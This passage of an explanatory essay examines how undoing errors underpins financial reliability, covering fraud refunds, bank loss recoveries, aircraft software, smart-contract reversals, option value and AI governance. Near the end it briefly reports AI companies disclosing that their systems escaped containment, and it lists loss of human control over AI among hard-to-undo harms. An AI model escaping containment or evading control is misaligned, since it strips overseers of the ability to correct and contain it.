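| False romance | £39.2 million | 67% |
| Fake investment | £221.5 million | 48% |
| Criminal poses as the victim's chief executive | £5.6 million | 20% |

These percentages combine refunds from banks with money recovered from the receiving accounts, so they overstate how much anyone took back from the thieves.

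These figures also reflect the shift towards international payments, which Britain's refund scheme doesn't cover. Losses through international payments rose 169 per cent between 2023 and 2025, against 21 per cent for Faster Payments. The scheme can't explain the whole difference, because it was in force for only part of that period and it protects victims without making payments easier to reverse.

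### When the customer makes the payment

Florêncio and Herley describe a thief who has the customer's password but can't pass the checks on an irreversible transfer. A thief who persuades the customer to send the money herself avoids that problem, because the customer has the right phone and identification, can sign any form, and will tell the bank that she wants to make the payment.

She is in effect doing the mule's job with her own money. If she had sent the $9,000 directly to the thief, she would be down $9,000 both before and after discovering the fraud, because Regulation E doesn't require a refund.

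Britain's refund scheme better protects a customer who is tricked into making a payment, but it brings back the self-theft problem, since a customer could pay an accomplice and claim to be a victim. Banks therefore have to judge whether the customer was deceived, which is harder than checking whether she made the payment.

British thieves now rely less on breaking into accounts. UK Finance reports that losses from unauthorised online, mobile and telephone banking fell from £199.5 million in 2021 to £104.4 million in 2025. Losses from authorised fraud were about the same in both years, but rose 25 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

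### AI and persuasion

AI can do much of the laborious work of persuading people one at a time. Wagman (2026) argues in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* that AI has made fraud far cheaper by producing thousands of convincing messages, voices and videos in seconds, each tailored to one person. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, adds that banks' monitoring rules are designed to catch human fraudsters and may miss networks of AI agents. She predicts trillions of dollars in losses but gives no calculation.

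The recorded losses are much smaller. The FBI received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information in 2025. These involved $893 million in losses, about 4 per cent of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, while "distress" scams, in which a criminal may clone the voice of a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

The true figure could be higher, because many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI. But some of the frauds in complaints that mention AI might also have succeeded without it. The FBI gives no comparable figures for earlier years, so its report can't show how fast the problem is growing.

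About 74 per cent of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, compared with 54 per cent of all losses. This is consistent with thieves using AI to persuade victims and cryptocurrency to make the payments hard to recover. Even without changing the recovery rate, AI could increase losses by making persuasion cheaper, which would let thieves profitably approach more people, including those with less to steal.

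### Checks, delays and recalls

British banks can compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account before they send a payment. This helps when a criminal has substituted his own account details for those of a real solicitor or builder the customer means to pay. If the customer intends to pay the criminal, for example for a fake investment, the name matches and the check doesn't help.

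UK Finance's figures fit this pattern. Losses from scams that redirect a payment or impersonate a trusted organisation fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a criminal, rose from about £200 million to £437 million. Payee checks probably contributed to the fall, but so did public warnings, and UK Finance doesn't separate their effects.

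Holding periods hinder mules, who can't forward money until the bank releases it. Under the US rules that Florêncio and Herley described in 2010, a bank could hold a deposit longer than usual if it was over $5,000 or the account was less than 30 days old.

Bank staff in Britain can call the police when they suspect that a customer in a branch is being deceived. UK Finance credits this arrangement with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. But only 6 per cent of authorised fraud losses came from payments made in branches, while 52 per cent came from mobile banking, where staff don't meet the customer.

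Florêncio and Herley thought the only effective way to reduce online fraud was to make mules harder to recruit. UK Finance reports that British banks and police disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, but it doesn't estimate how much fraud this prevented. Its report also includes data from the fraud-detection company BioCatch, which found that reported mule activity rose 16 per cent that year.

If the money has already left, the best remaining option is to freeze it before the mule or thief moves it again. An FBI team set up in 2018 asks receiving banks to freeze it and can follow the money to a second bank. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions for a property purchase. The team had the account frozen. Its owner was another fraud victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

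The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the payment because of the earlier freeze, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take. This is much better than the 4 per cent frozen after the Bybit theft, but the team can act only when a victim reports the payment quickly and a bank still holds the money. The amount it froze equalled about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

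## How much of finance's reliability comes from undoing errors

The claim that finance's reliability depends on undoing errors is about errors rather than theft. Financial firms might instead lose little to faulty software because they test it well, keep backup systems, or have enough money to absorb the losses. Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation, since it can't deter a bug.

These explanations apply at different points. Testing reduces the number of failures, and a backup keeps a service running when a machine breaks. Undoing errors raises the recovery rate *r* once something has gone wrong. Capital, the owners' money that a firm can lose before it fails, lets the firm survive the loss but doesn't reduce it.

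### A model of precaution

A simple model shows why low losses can't settle the question. It is only an illustration, similar to Shavell's model of accidents. A firm chooses *p*, the probability that its software fails in a given year. A failure costs *L*, and the firm recovers the share *r*. Suppose the firm spends *k* ln(1/*p*) on prevention, so that every tenfold cut in *p* costs the same amount, about 2.3*k*. It then minimises

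*k* ln(1/*p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*.

If the firm lets *p* rise slightly, it saves *k*/*p* on prevention for each unit of increase and adds (1 − *r*)*L* to its expected losses. Its total cost is lowest where these are equal, which gives

*p*\* = *k* / ((1 − *r*)*L*).

With *k* = £10,000 and *L* = £10 million, two firms that differ only in their recovery rates make very different choices:

| | Recovers nothing (*r* = 0) | Recovers 99% (*r* = 0.99) |
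|---|---|---|
| Chosen failure probability | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Spending on prevention | £69,078 | £23,026 |
| Expected gross loss | £10,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Expected net loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |

The second firm's software fails 100 times as often, but both firms expect the same net loss. Being able to undo errors saves the second firm about £46,000 a year on prevention. If it used the same software where it could recover nothing, its expected loss would rise to £1 million a year.

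The net losses match exactly because of the formula for prevention costs. If prevention instead cost £10/*p*, the first firm would still choose *p* = 0.001, but the second would choose *p* = 0.01 and expect a net loss of £1,000, which is lower than the first firm's even though its software is less reliable.

The model also leaves out the cost of recovery. If recovering from each failure cost the second firm £100,000 in staff time, it would choose a failure probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1. The model also applies only if the firm knows *p*, bears the whole loss and is indifferent to risk. A firm would spend more on prevention if it feared bankruptcy, and less if its customers bore the loss.

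### When firms change their software

New software is a common source of failure. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examined more than a million changes that 23 British financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. About 1.6 per cent of all changes, and 3.8 per cent of those the firms classed as major, caused an incident, such as a service interruption. Customers could notice only 14 per cent of the incidents.

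A success rate above 98 per cent looks like evidence that prevention works, and some details support that reading. Firms that frequently released small changes had fewer problems than firms that released many at once. Firms with less outdated technology also had fewer problems. The committees that reviewed major changes probably contributed less to prevention, since they approved over 90 per cent of the changes they saw and some rejected none all year.

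Small changes may be easier to reverse, and some methods combine prevention with undoing. In a canary deployment, a firm might send 10 per cent of its traffic to a new program while the old one handles the rest, then raise the share as it gains confidence. The small share limits the damage and tests the program under real conditions, and the firm can return to the old version if something goes wrong. It would be hard to tell which of these kept a loss low.

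Firms told the FCA that well-tested rollback plans were important for protecting customers. The FCA's review doesn't report how often firms used these plans or how much money the incidents cost, so we can't tell from it what share of the potential damage the plans undid. Its figures also depend on what each firm recorded as an incident, and it gives the total number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another.

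Rolling back software can also cause a failure. *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes a British bank that backed out a software upgrade on 17 June 2012. The upgraded and previous versions were incompatible, and three days later customers could not use online banking or get accurate balances. Some customers abroad could not withdraw cash. The failure affected about 6.5 million people, and one of the bank's subsidiaries did not fully recover until 10 July. Firms therefore have to test a rollback like any other software change.

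### What banks recover

The best public data on recoveries come from Frame, Lazaryan and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Loss Recoveries and the Macroeconomic Environment*. They used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 35 large US banking groups, covering losses of at least $10,000 between 2005 and 2019. These are operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. The four categories most relevant here are:

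| Type of event | Events | Gross loss | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by outsiders | 377,881 | $15.7 billion | 11.6% |
| Processing errors | 202,676 | $47.5 billion | 3.7% |
| Business disruption and system failures | 5,409 | $3.8 billion | 3.5% |
| Failures of duty to clients and faulty products | 70,369 | $267.6 billion | 1.5% |
| All events, including other types | 709,546 | $347.2 billion | 7.6% |

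These averages give a small loss the same weight as a large one, and they leave out insurance payments. Banks recovered nothing in almost 88 per cent of cases.

Loss data probably leave out errors that a bank reverses before it records a loss, so a recovery rate of 3.5 per cent is weaker evidence against the dependence claim than it first appears. Suppose a bank makes 100 errors of $1 million each and reverses 95 of them the same day. It records the other five as losses and later recovers 3.7 per cent of that $5 million, or $185,000. The bank has recovered more than 95 per cent of the money, but the loss data show a recovery rate of 3.7 per cent.

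The data are therefore consistent with banks undoing many errors early, or very few at all, but they do show that banks seldom recover much once an error has become a recorded loss. We can't infer from them how well customers fared, because a bank that compensates its customers in full may record the payment as its own loss.

Recovery rates also fall in recessions, so a bank that relies on recovering money can expect to recover less of it when it most needs it. Frame and colleagues think the main reason is that banks' risk staff have too many losses to pursue at once, though the people who owe the money may also be less able to pay.

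European data have a similar gap. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities (the ESAs). About half the reports gave costs below €1,000, including zero, and only about 3 per cent recorded any recovery. Firms had to report costs before deducting recoveries, so recoveries can't explain the low costs.

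The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) suggest that firms detected incidents early and contained them. Containment could include undoing errors, since firms' repairs included correcting or reconstructing data. The cost figures are unreliable. Some reports gave a cost of zero, another 15 per cent left the field blank, and some firms entered dates where the form asked for the amount recovered. Many of the zeros may be wrong, because firms are supposed to count staff time as a cost.

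ORX is an association through which banks share loss data. Its *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports €13.8 billion of gross losses in one year, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five. Gross losses are counted before recoveries, so better recovery can't explain the fall. ORX links it to fewer problems with conduct and transactions, possibly because of digitalisation. This points to prevention rather than recovery, but conduct problems are often not software errors, and a single good year could be luck.

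### Capital and backup systems

The same US data support the explanation that capital absorbs the losses. The 35 banking groups' losses averaged about $23 billion a year, and the groups seem to have paid for most of that themselves. Frame and colleagues cite research showing that operational losses exceeded a quarter of the largest US banks' net income between 2001 and 2016. Recorded system failures made up about 1 per cent of the $347 billion, so as a group these banks could have absorbed those losses without recovering anything, although Knight Capital, a much smaller firm, needed a rescue after a single failure.

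Capital rules don't distinguish between firms that prevent errors and firms that undo them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the global rules, says banks should calculate their average annual operational losses net of recoveries. The two firms in the model would look the same by that measure.

Some of finance's reliability also comes from redundancy, meaning spare equipment that can take over when a part fails. On 27 February 2025 a storage fault stopped T2, the system that settles large payments in euros, for about 10 hours, and some salaries and pensions arrived late. The European Supervisory Authorities report that the central banks running T2 switched to a second site and checked the data before restarting.

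Two months later a power cut hit Spain and Portugal. Major banks' data centres kept running on generators, but many customers still couldn't pay because shops' card terminals had lost power or their connection.

A second site helps when a disk fails or the power goes out. It is much less useful against a bug, because a second computer running the same program will usually produce the same error.

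### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers face this problem too, but they cannot undo a crash. Safety engineers have often required critical flight systems to have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), showed that nobody could demonstrate such reliability by testing.

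Their argument starts from a simple formula:

expected test time = average time between failures × failures to observe / number of copies tested.

A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take:

| Copies tested at once | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
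| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even at a looser target of one failure in a billion hours, one copy would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing once. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would take longer, because one failure is very little evidence.

Faster tests help only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. But flight controls take 10 or more inputs a second, so testers can save little time.

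Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. In one experiment Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The remaining hope was redundancy, with three teams writing separate programs for the same task and the aircraft acting on the majority's answer. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance that two programs fail together at some point in an hour is about one in 93 million if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in 93 if they always coincide in the worst way.

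Failures in separately written versions of a program are unlikely to be independent, because different programmers can misunderstand the same difficult case. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can't rule out rarer shared failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably miss it.

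Littlewood similarly found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest levels of software reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests but states that they can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Engineers can make aircraft software highly reliable without being able to reverse its failures. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, and software causes few crashes. But it is hard to know whether the software is reliable before passengers board. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

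### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can avoid the need for a million years of testing. Engineers state a property a program should have, such as never reading outside its own memory, and write a proof that the property holds for every permitted input. Another program then checks each step of the proof.

Formal verification has taken too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some of these proofs, so verification could require much less expert work.

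A proof covers only the property that the engineers stated. Even if a bank proved that its software always posts equal debits and credits, the software could still record Bob's $300 deposit as $3,000 on both sides. The 737 MAX software largely followed its design, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes. A proof also doesn't cover old code that someone forgot to remove from a server, as happened at Knight.

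Even so, cheaper proofs make prevention more attractive. In the model, when *k* falls from £10,000 to £1,000, the firm that recovers 99 per cent of its losses lowers its chosen failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01. If AI reduces the cost of prevention that much, financial firms could depend less on undoing errors.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out automatically, are a closer comparison to banks than aircraft are. They lend, trade and hold deposits much as banks do, but on ledgers designed to be permanent. If finance depends heavily on undoing errors, similar work should be more dangerous on these ledgers.

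Theft seems to take a larger share of cryptocurrency's value than outside fraud takes of bank assets. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) puts cryptocurrency thefts at $7.8 billion in 2020 and $14 billion in 2021, but those totals match Chainalysis's estimates of everything that criminals' addresses received, including the proceeds of scams. Chainalysis put theft alone at about $3.2 billion in 2021, or about 0.16 per cent of the roughly $2 trillion that all cryptocurrencies were then worth. The 35 US banking groups lost about $1 billion a year to outside fraud on assets of around $10 trillion or more, or at most about 0.01 per cent.

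The comparison is rough because the bank figures leave out losses under $10,000 and much of what customers lose without a refund, and because cryptocurrency prices swing widely. Both figures mainly measure crime rather than honest error, but errors do happen on blockchains. Wang and colleagues describe a vote in May 2022 to send $36 million to an address on the Juno blockchain. The address contained a typo, and the money was lost.

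People can sometimes undo even blockchain transactions. In June 2016 a thief attacked The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. The program sent withdrawals before reducing the investor's balance, so the thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate account for about four weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

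This was closer to a compensating entry than a rollback, because unrelated transactions stayed in place. It worked because the holding period had stopped the thief from moving the money. It also split the ledger in two, because people who thought the record should be final kept running the old software. Their version is now called Ethereum Classic, and the theft was never reversed on it.

The operators of some newer blockchains have intervened faster. In May 2025 a thief used an arithmetic bug to take about $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. The operators who approve Sui's transactions blocked addresses holding about $160 million of it and later voted to return that money. The thief had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's operators could not block it.

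Rewinding a whole blockchain is harder. In December 2025 the organisation behind the Flow blockchain proposed erasing several hours of activity after a theft of about $3.9 million. Companies that had moved customers' money on or off Flow during those hours objected, because the rewind would have erased only Flow's half of each transfer. The organisation dropped the plan. Gray's rule that others may rely on a transaction once it commits applies to blockchains as well as databases.

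### The ERC-20R proposal

Wang and colleagues proposed building reversal into the tokens themselves. Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20, and ERC-20R is a version of it in which transfers stay open to dispute for a limited time, say four days:

1. The victim asks for a freeze, submits evidence and puts up a stake, which the victim loses if the judges reject the request.
2. A decentralised group of judges decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens.
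3. Both sides present evidence in a trial that may last weeks or months.
4. The judges either return the tokens to the victim or release them.

The thief may have passed the tokens on by then, so the software traces them. Suppose he steals 1,000 tokens, keeps 500 and sends 250 to each of two other accounts. If the tokens are still there, the software freezes 500 in his account and 250 in each of the others. If the owners of those two accounts are honest, a successful claim moves the loss to them, much as cancelling a share trade can move a loss to an honest trader.

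Each account has a reversible balance for tokens received in the past four days and a non-reversible balance for the rest. Someone selling ordinary ether for recently received ERC-20R tokens would wait until nobody could take the tokens back. Two people exchanging reversible tokens don't need to wait, because if one transfer is reversed, the other party can ask to reverse the matching one. Wang and colleagues expect this to encourage other tokens to become reversible.

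An earlier design let the sender recall a payment within 30 days, so a customer could pay for a service, receive it, and take the money back on day 28. Judges protect the seller, but they bring back the cost of mediation that Bitcoin's inventor wanted to avoid. They could also be wrong or corrupt, although the software would stop them from reversing a transfer after the four days.

ERC-20R would work best for thefts that victims notice at once, as they often do when a smart contract loses a large sum. It would do little for someone who discovers an investment fraud months later. Thieves could also concentrate on tokens whose transfers remain irreversible. The proposal's prototype shows that the mechanism is feasible, but not how much money it would save.

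### Other differences between the fields

Comparing finance with aircraft software or with smart contracts does not isolate the effect of reversibility. Aircraft software is very reliable without any undo, which suggests that reliability doesn't require reversibility, but smart contracts lose far more than banks, which suggests that reversibility helps.

Aircraft makers spend years on certification and change their software slowly, and few people profit from making it fail. By contrast, the 23 financial firms in the FCA review made more than a million changes in one year. A bank that followed aviation's methods might have fewer errors but take years to offer a new kind of payment.

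Smart contracts differ from banks in ways other than irreversibility. Their code is often public, so anyone can look for bugs, and a successful attacker gets paid immediately. Many developers are small teams that couldn't repay their users, and few have a regulator checking how much capital they hold. The model predicts that a firm with a recovery rate of zero will invest heavily in prevention, but only if the firm bears the loss. When users bear it, weak incentives could explain high losses just as well as irreversibility does.

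Comparisons within finance avoid some of these problems. T2's settlements are final, so its operators can't make it reliable by reversing payments. Its users depend on prevention, backups and careful checks before settlement. Card networks let customers dispute payments for weeks and tolerate regular errors and fraud. This suggests that undoing matters a great deal for card payments and for mistakes inside a bank's own ledger, but it doesn't support the broader claim that finance tolerates software errors mainly because it can undo or repay them.

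A better test would compare two systems at the same bank, such as its card payment software and its wire transfer software. Researchers would need to know how often each one failed, how much the bank spent on prevention, and how much money it recovered before recording a loss. If the wire software failed less often and cost more to test, that would fit the model's prediction that firms replace undoing errors with preventing them when they have to. Banks probably have much of this information in their internal reports of near misses.

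## How irreversibility changes a decision

A bank that can reverse its errors doesn't need to prevent as many of them. It can also act sooner, because it can undo a decision that turns out badly. When it can't undo the decision, waiting for more information becomes more valuable. Two 1974 papers made this argument precise.

### The redwood forest and the Paris ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an authority that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If the authority keeps the forest, it can still log next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but if it logs now, it can't get the old trees back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes their conclusion that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision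 "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher, who co-wrote the redwood example, admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that he had made this mistake, along with generations of other cost-benefit analysts.

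Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open. It arises when the future is uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible.

### A bank's new payment program

Suppose a bank has written a new payment program that has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. The bank can release it now or wait three months for test results that will show whether it is harmful. If the bank waits, it will lose some customers, so a safe program would earn $15 million instead of $20 million.

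| Choice | Safe (80%) | Harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, harm can't be undone | $20 million | −$60 million | $4 million |
| Wait for the results | $15 million | $0 | $12 million |
| Release now, harm can be undone | $20 million | −$10 million | $14 million |

If the bank only compares releasing the program now with never releasing it, it will release now, because $4 million is better than nothing. That comparison leaves out waiting, which has an expected value of $12 million. But if the bank could undo the harm, limiting its total loss to $10 million, releasing now would be worth $14 million and would be the best choice.

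The general rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is to commit only when delay costs more than the information is worth. Here the expected cost of delay is 0.8 × $5 million = $4 million. The expected saving from the test results is 0.2 × $60 million = $12 million if the harm is irreversible, but only 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million if it isn't.

The bank's tolerance for risk changes too. If it must release the program now or never, it should do so when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If it can wait, it should release now only when that chance is below about 8 per cent. If it can undo the harm for $10 million, the threshold rises to 33 per cent.

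Releasing now can be better than waiting even if undoing the release isn't cheap. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, releasing now is better as long as a harmful release costs less than $20 million in total. In the extreme case of a fully reversible investment, *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* finds that uncertainty has no effect on timing.

Fisher's proof rests on a simple inequality. Let *A* be the uncertain value of acting later and *B* the value of not acting. Then

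E[max(*A*, *B*)] ≥ max(E[*A*], E[*B*]),

where E means the expected value. On the left, the bank learns which choice is better before it chooses, and on the right it has to choose by the averages. If a late release of a harmful program still costs $60 million, the left side is $12 million and the right side is zero. The result doesn't depend on the bank disliking risk.

Economists disagree about which difference to call option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning for someone who waits ($12 million here) from the net advantage of waiting over acting now ($8 million).

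*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) says that the original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices like this one and hold even when waiting is costly. When the question is how much to invest, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

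### Ruin under repetition

The bank in this example could lose $60 million and keep operating, but some losses leave nobody able to continue. Even a small risk of such a loss becomes very dangerous when taken repeatedly. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) calls these cases ruin problems and gives the example of a gambler who loses his entire fortune and can't return to the game.

If 100 gamblers each take a 1 per cent risk of ruin once, about one of them goes broke and the rest are unaffected. If one gambler takes the same risk 100 times in a row, her chance of surviving is

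0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A gambler who stakes everything on each bet will probably be ruined if she keeps betting, even when each bet has a positive expected return, because one loss leaves her with nothing to bet. Suppose each bet has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 2 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. After 100 bets, her expected wealth is about 2.7 times what she started with, but this averages a 37 per cent chance of having 7.2 times as much and a 63 per cent chance of having nothing. After 1,000 bets, her expected wealth is about 17,000 times what she started with, but her chance of having any money at all is about one in 23,000.

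A firm takes on 100 independent projects, each with a 99 per cent chance of earning $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million. It has a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss. But if it has enough money to absorb its losses, it can expect to finish about $89 million ahead, because the earnings from the other projects more than cover them.

A firm that investigates a recoverable loss can also learn what to fix before the next project. After its smaller loss in 2011, Knight Capital investigated only the system that had caused it.

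Repetition makes ruin nearly certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the gambler's risk started at 1 per cent and halved with every bet, she would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving however long she played. She would have to learn how to reduce the risk without being ruined first, though, so the lessons would have to come from tests, near misses or other people's losses. *The Precautionary Principle* goes further than this arithmetic supports, recommending that ruin be avoided whatever the sacrifice. Taken literally, that would rule out driving to work, which carries a small risk of death every day.

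### Sunstein's principle

Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. He has a separate principle for catastrophic harm, based partly on people's tendency to underrate very large losses.

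US law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that courts should often halt a project if the agency had skipped the study, because officials seldom tear down a nearly finished project. On this view, a decision can become irreversible well before the project does any physical damage.

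Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm mean a serious change for the worse that would be impossible or extremely expensive to reverse. He is replying to the objection that every act is irreversible because time runs in only one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece, for example, can never spend that July anywhere else. Sunstein accepts this, and he also accepts that reversibility is usually a matter of cost. His narrower definition excludes permanent but minor losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, which don't need a special principle to prevent them.

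He adds that people sometimes call a loss irreversible because what was lost was unique, as with an extinct species. This is close to Goodin's point that money can't make up for some losses. Being unique doesn't make a species infinitely valuable, since people still decide how much to spend on saving it.

A more serious objection is that delay can also cause irreversible losses. A court order that stops a logging road might save a forest, but it might also keep foresters from removing diseased trees before the infection spreads. Money spent on reducing greenhouse gas emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. Using less fossil fuel can also mean building more nuclear plants, which carry their own irreversible risks.

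Sunstein recommends comparing the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, which can favour either waiting or acting. Suppose the bank's old payment program has a chance *q* of causing a separate $60 million loss during the three months of testing. Waiting is then worth $12 million − *q* × $60 million, so the bank should release the new program now if *q* is above 20 per cent. For climate change, Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from warming justify the irreversible cost of cutting emissions.

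He also concedes that flexibility can be harmful. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would choose badly once he heard the Sirens. A trading limit that traders can't override works the same way.

### Learning while waiting

Option value also depends on learning something during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

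The learning doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the bank's tests never raise a false alarm but catch only a share *s* of harmful programs. If the bank releases every program that passes, waiting is worth

0.8 × $15 million − 0.2 × (1 − *s*) × $60 million = *s* × $12 million.

Releasing now is worth $4 million, so waiting is better only if the tests catch more than a third of harmful programs. If they catch none, the bank loses customers by waiting and gets no benefit.

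Sometimes the only way to learn is to try something on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, points out that a firm learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation by waiting. A limited pilot costs something but leaves the larger decision open. If our bank needed a three-month, $2 million pilot to get a definite answer, the pilot would be worth $10 million after its cost, well above the $4 million from releasing now. But a pilot is useful only if the harm appears during the pilot and doesn't spread beyond it.

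In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a similar conclusion for whole economies. In their model, society learns about a new technology's risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply option value to AI governance. They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later, by requiring developers to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. LawAI (2026), the research institute where Winter is director and Bullock is a senior research fellow, says it will emphasise this approach in 2026.

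Winter and Bullock argue that regulation is hard to reverse. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new law. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal in the US Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, because it would have removed an option before anyone knew whether they would need it.

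Someone who thinks AI development is the irreversible step could use the same reasoning to argue for restricting it now. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. They also acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough if serious dangers appear. Their case therefore depends on governments learning of a danger in time to act. In August 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their systems had escaped containment, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, saying that voluntary reports had proved insufficient.

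Delaying AI development has its own drawbacks and conditions. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of running existing models from the danger of building stronger ones. A pause in development stops only the danger from building stronger models. If existing models carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month, the risk over a year-long pause would be about 11 per cent.

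The benefit of the pause also depends on what developers do during it. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, they learn nothing about safety. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent by putting all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. Those figures are based on a forecasting group's judgements, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

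## Which AI harms could be undone or compensated

How long to wait before releasing an AI system depends partly on which of its possible harms someone could undo. The five conditions for undoing a transaction also work as a checklist for AI harms. The entries below are rough judgements about a typical case of each harm:

| Harm | Record | Timely detection | Reachable recipient | Restorable or replaceable loss | Surviving institution |
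|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment by an AI agent | Yes | Usually | Depends on the channel | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted data with a separate backup | Yes | Usually | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted data without a backup | No | Usually | Not needed | Sometimes, by redoing the work | Usually |
| Disclosed secrets | Often | Often late | Rarely | Passwords yes, private facts no | Yes |
| Released model weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
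| Deaths from an engineered pathogen | Partial | Often late | No | No | Probably |
| Loss of human control over AI | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on how long it lasts | Doubtful |

### Payments and deleted data

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose Ann asks one to buy a $60 pair of shoes and it buys ten pairs. If it paid by card, the shop may refund the extra $540. A dispute through her bank is less certain to succeed, because Ann gave the agent her card and the bank may treat the purchase as authorised. If the agent instead sent $600 in cryptocurrency to a fake shop, she will probably get nothing back.

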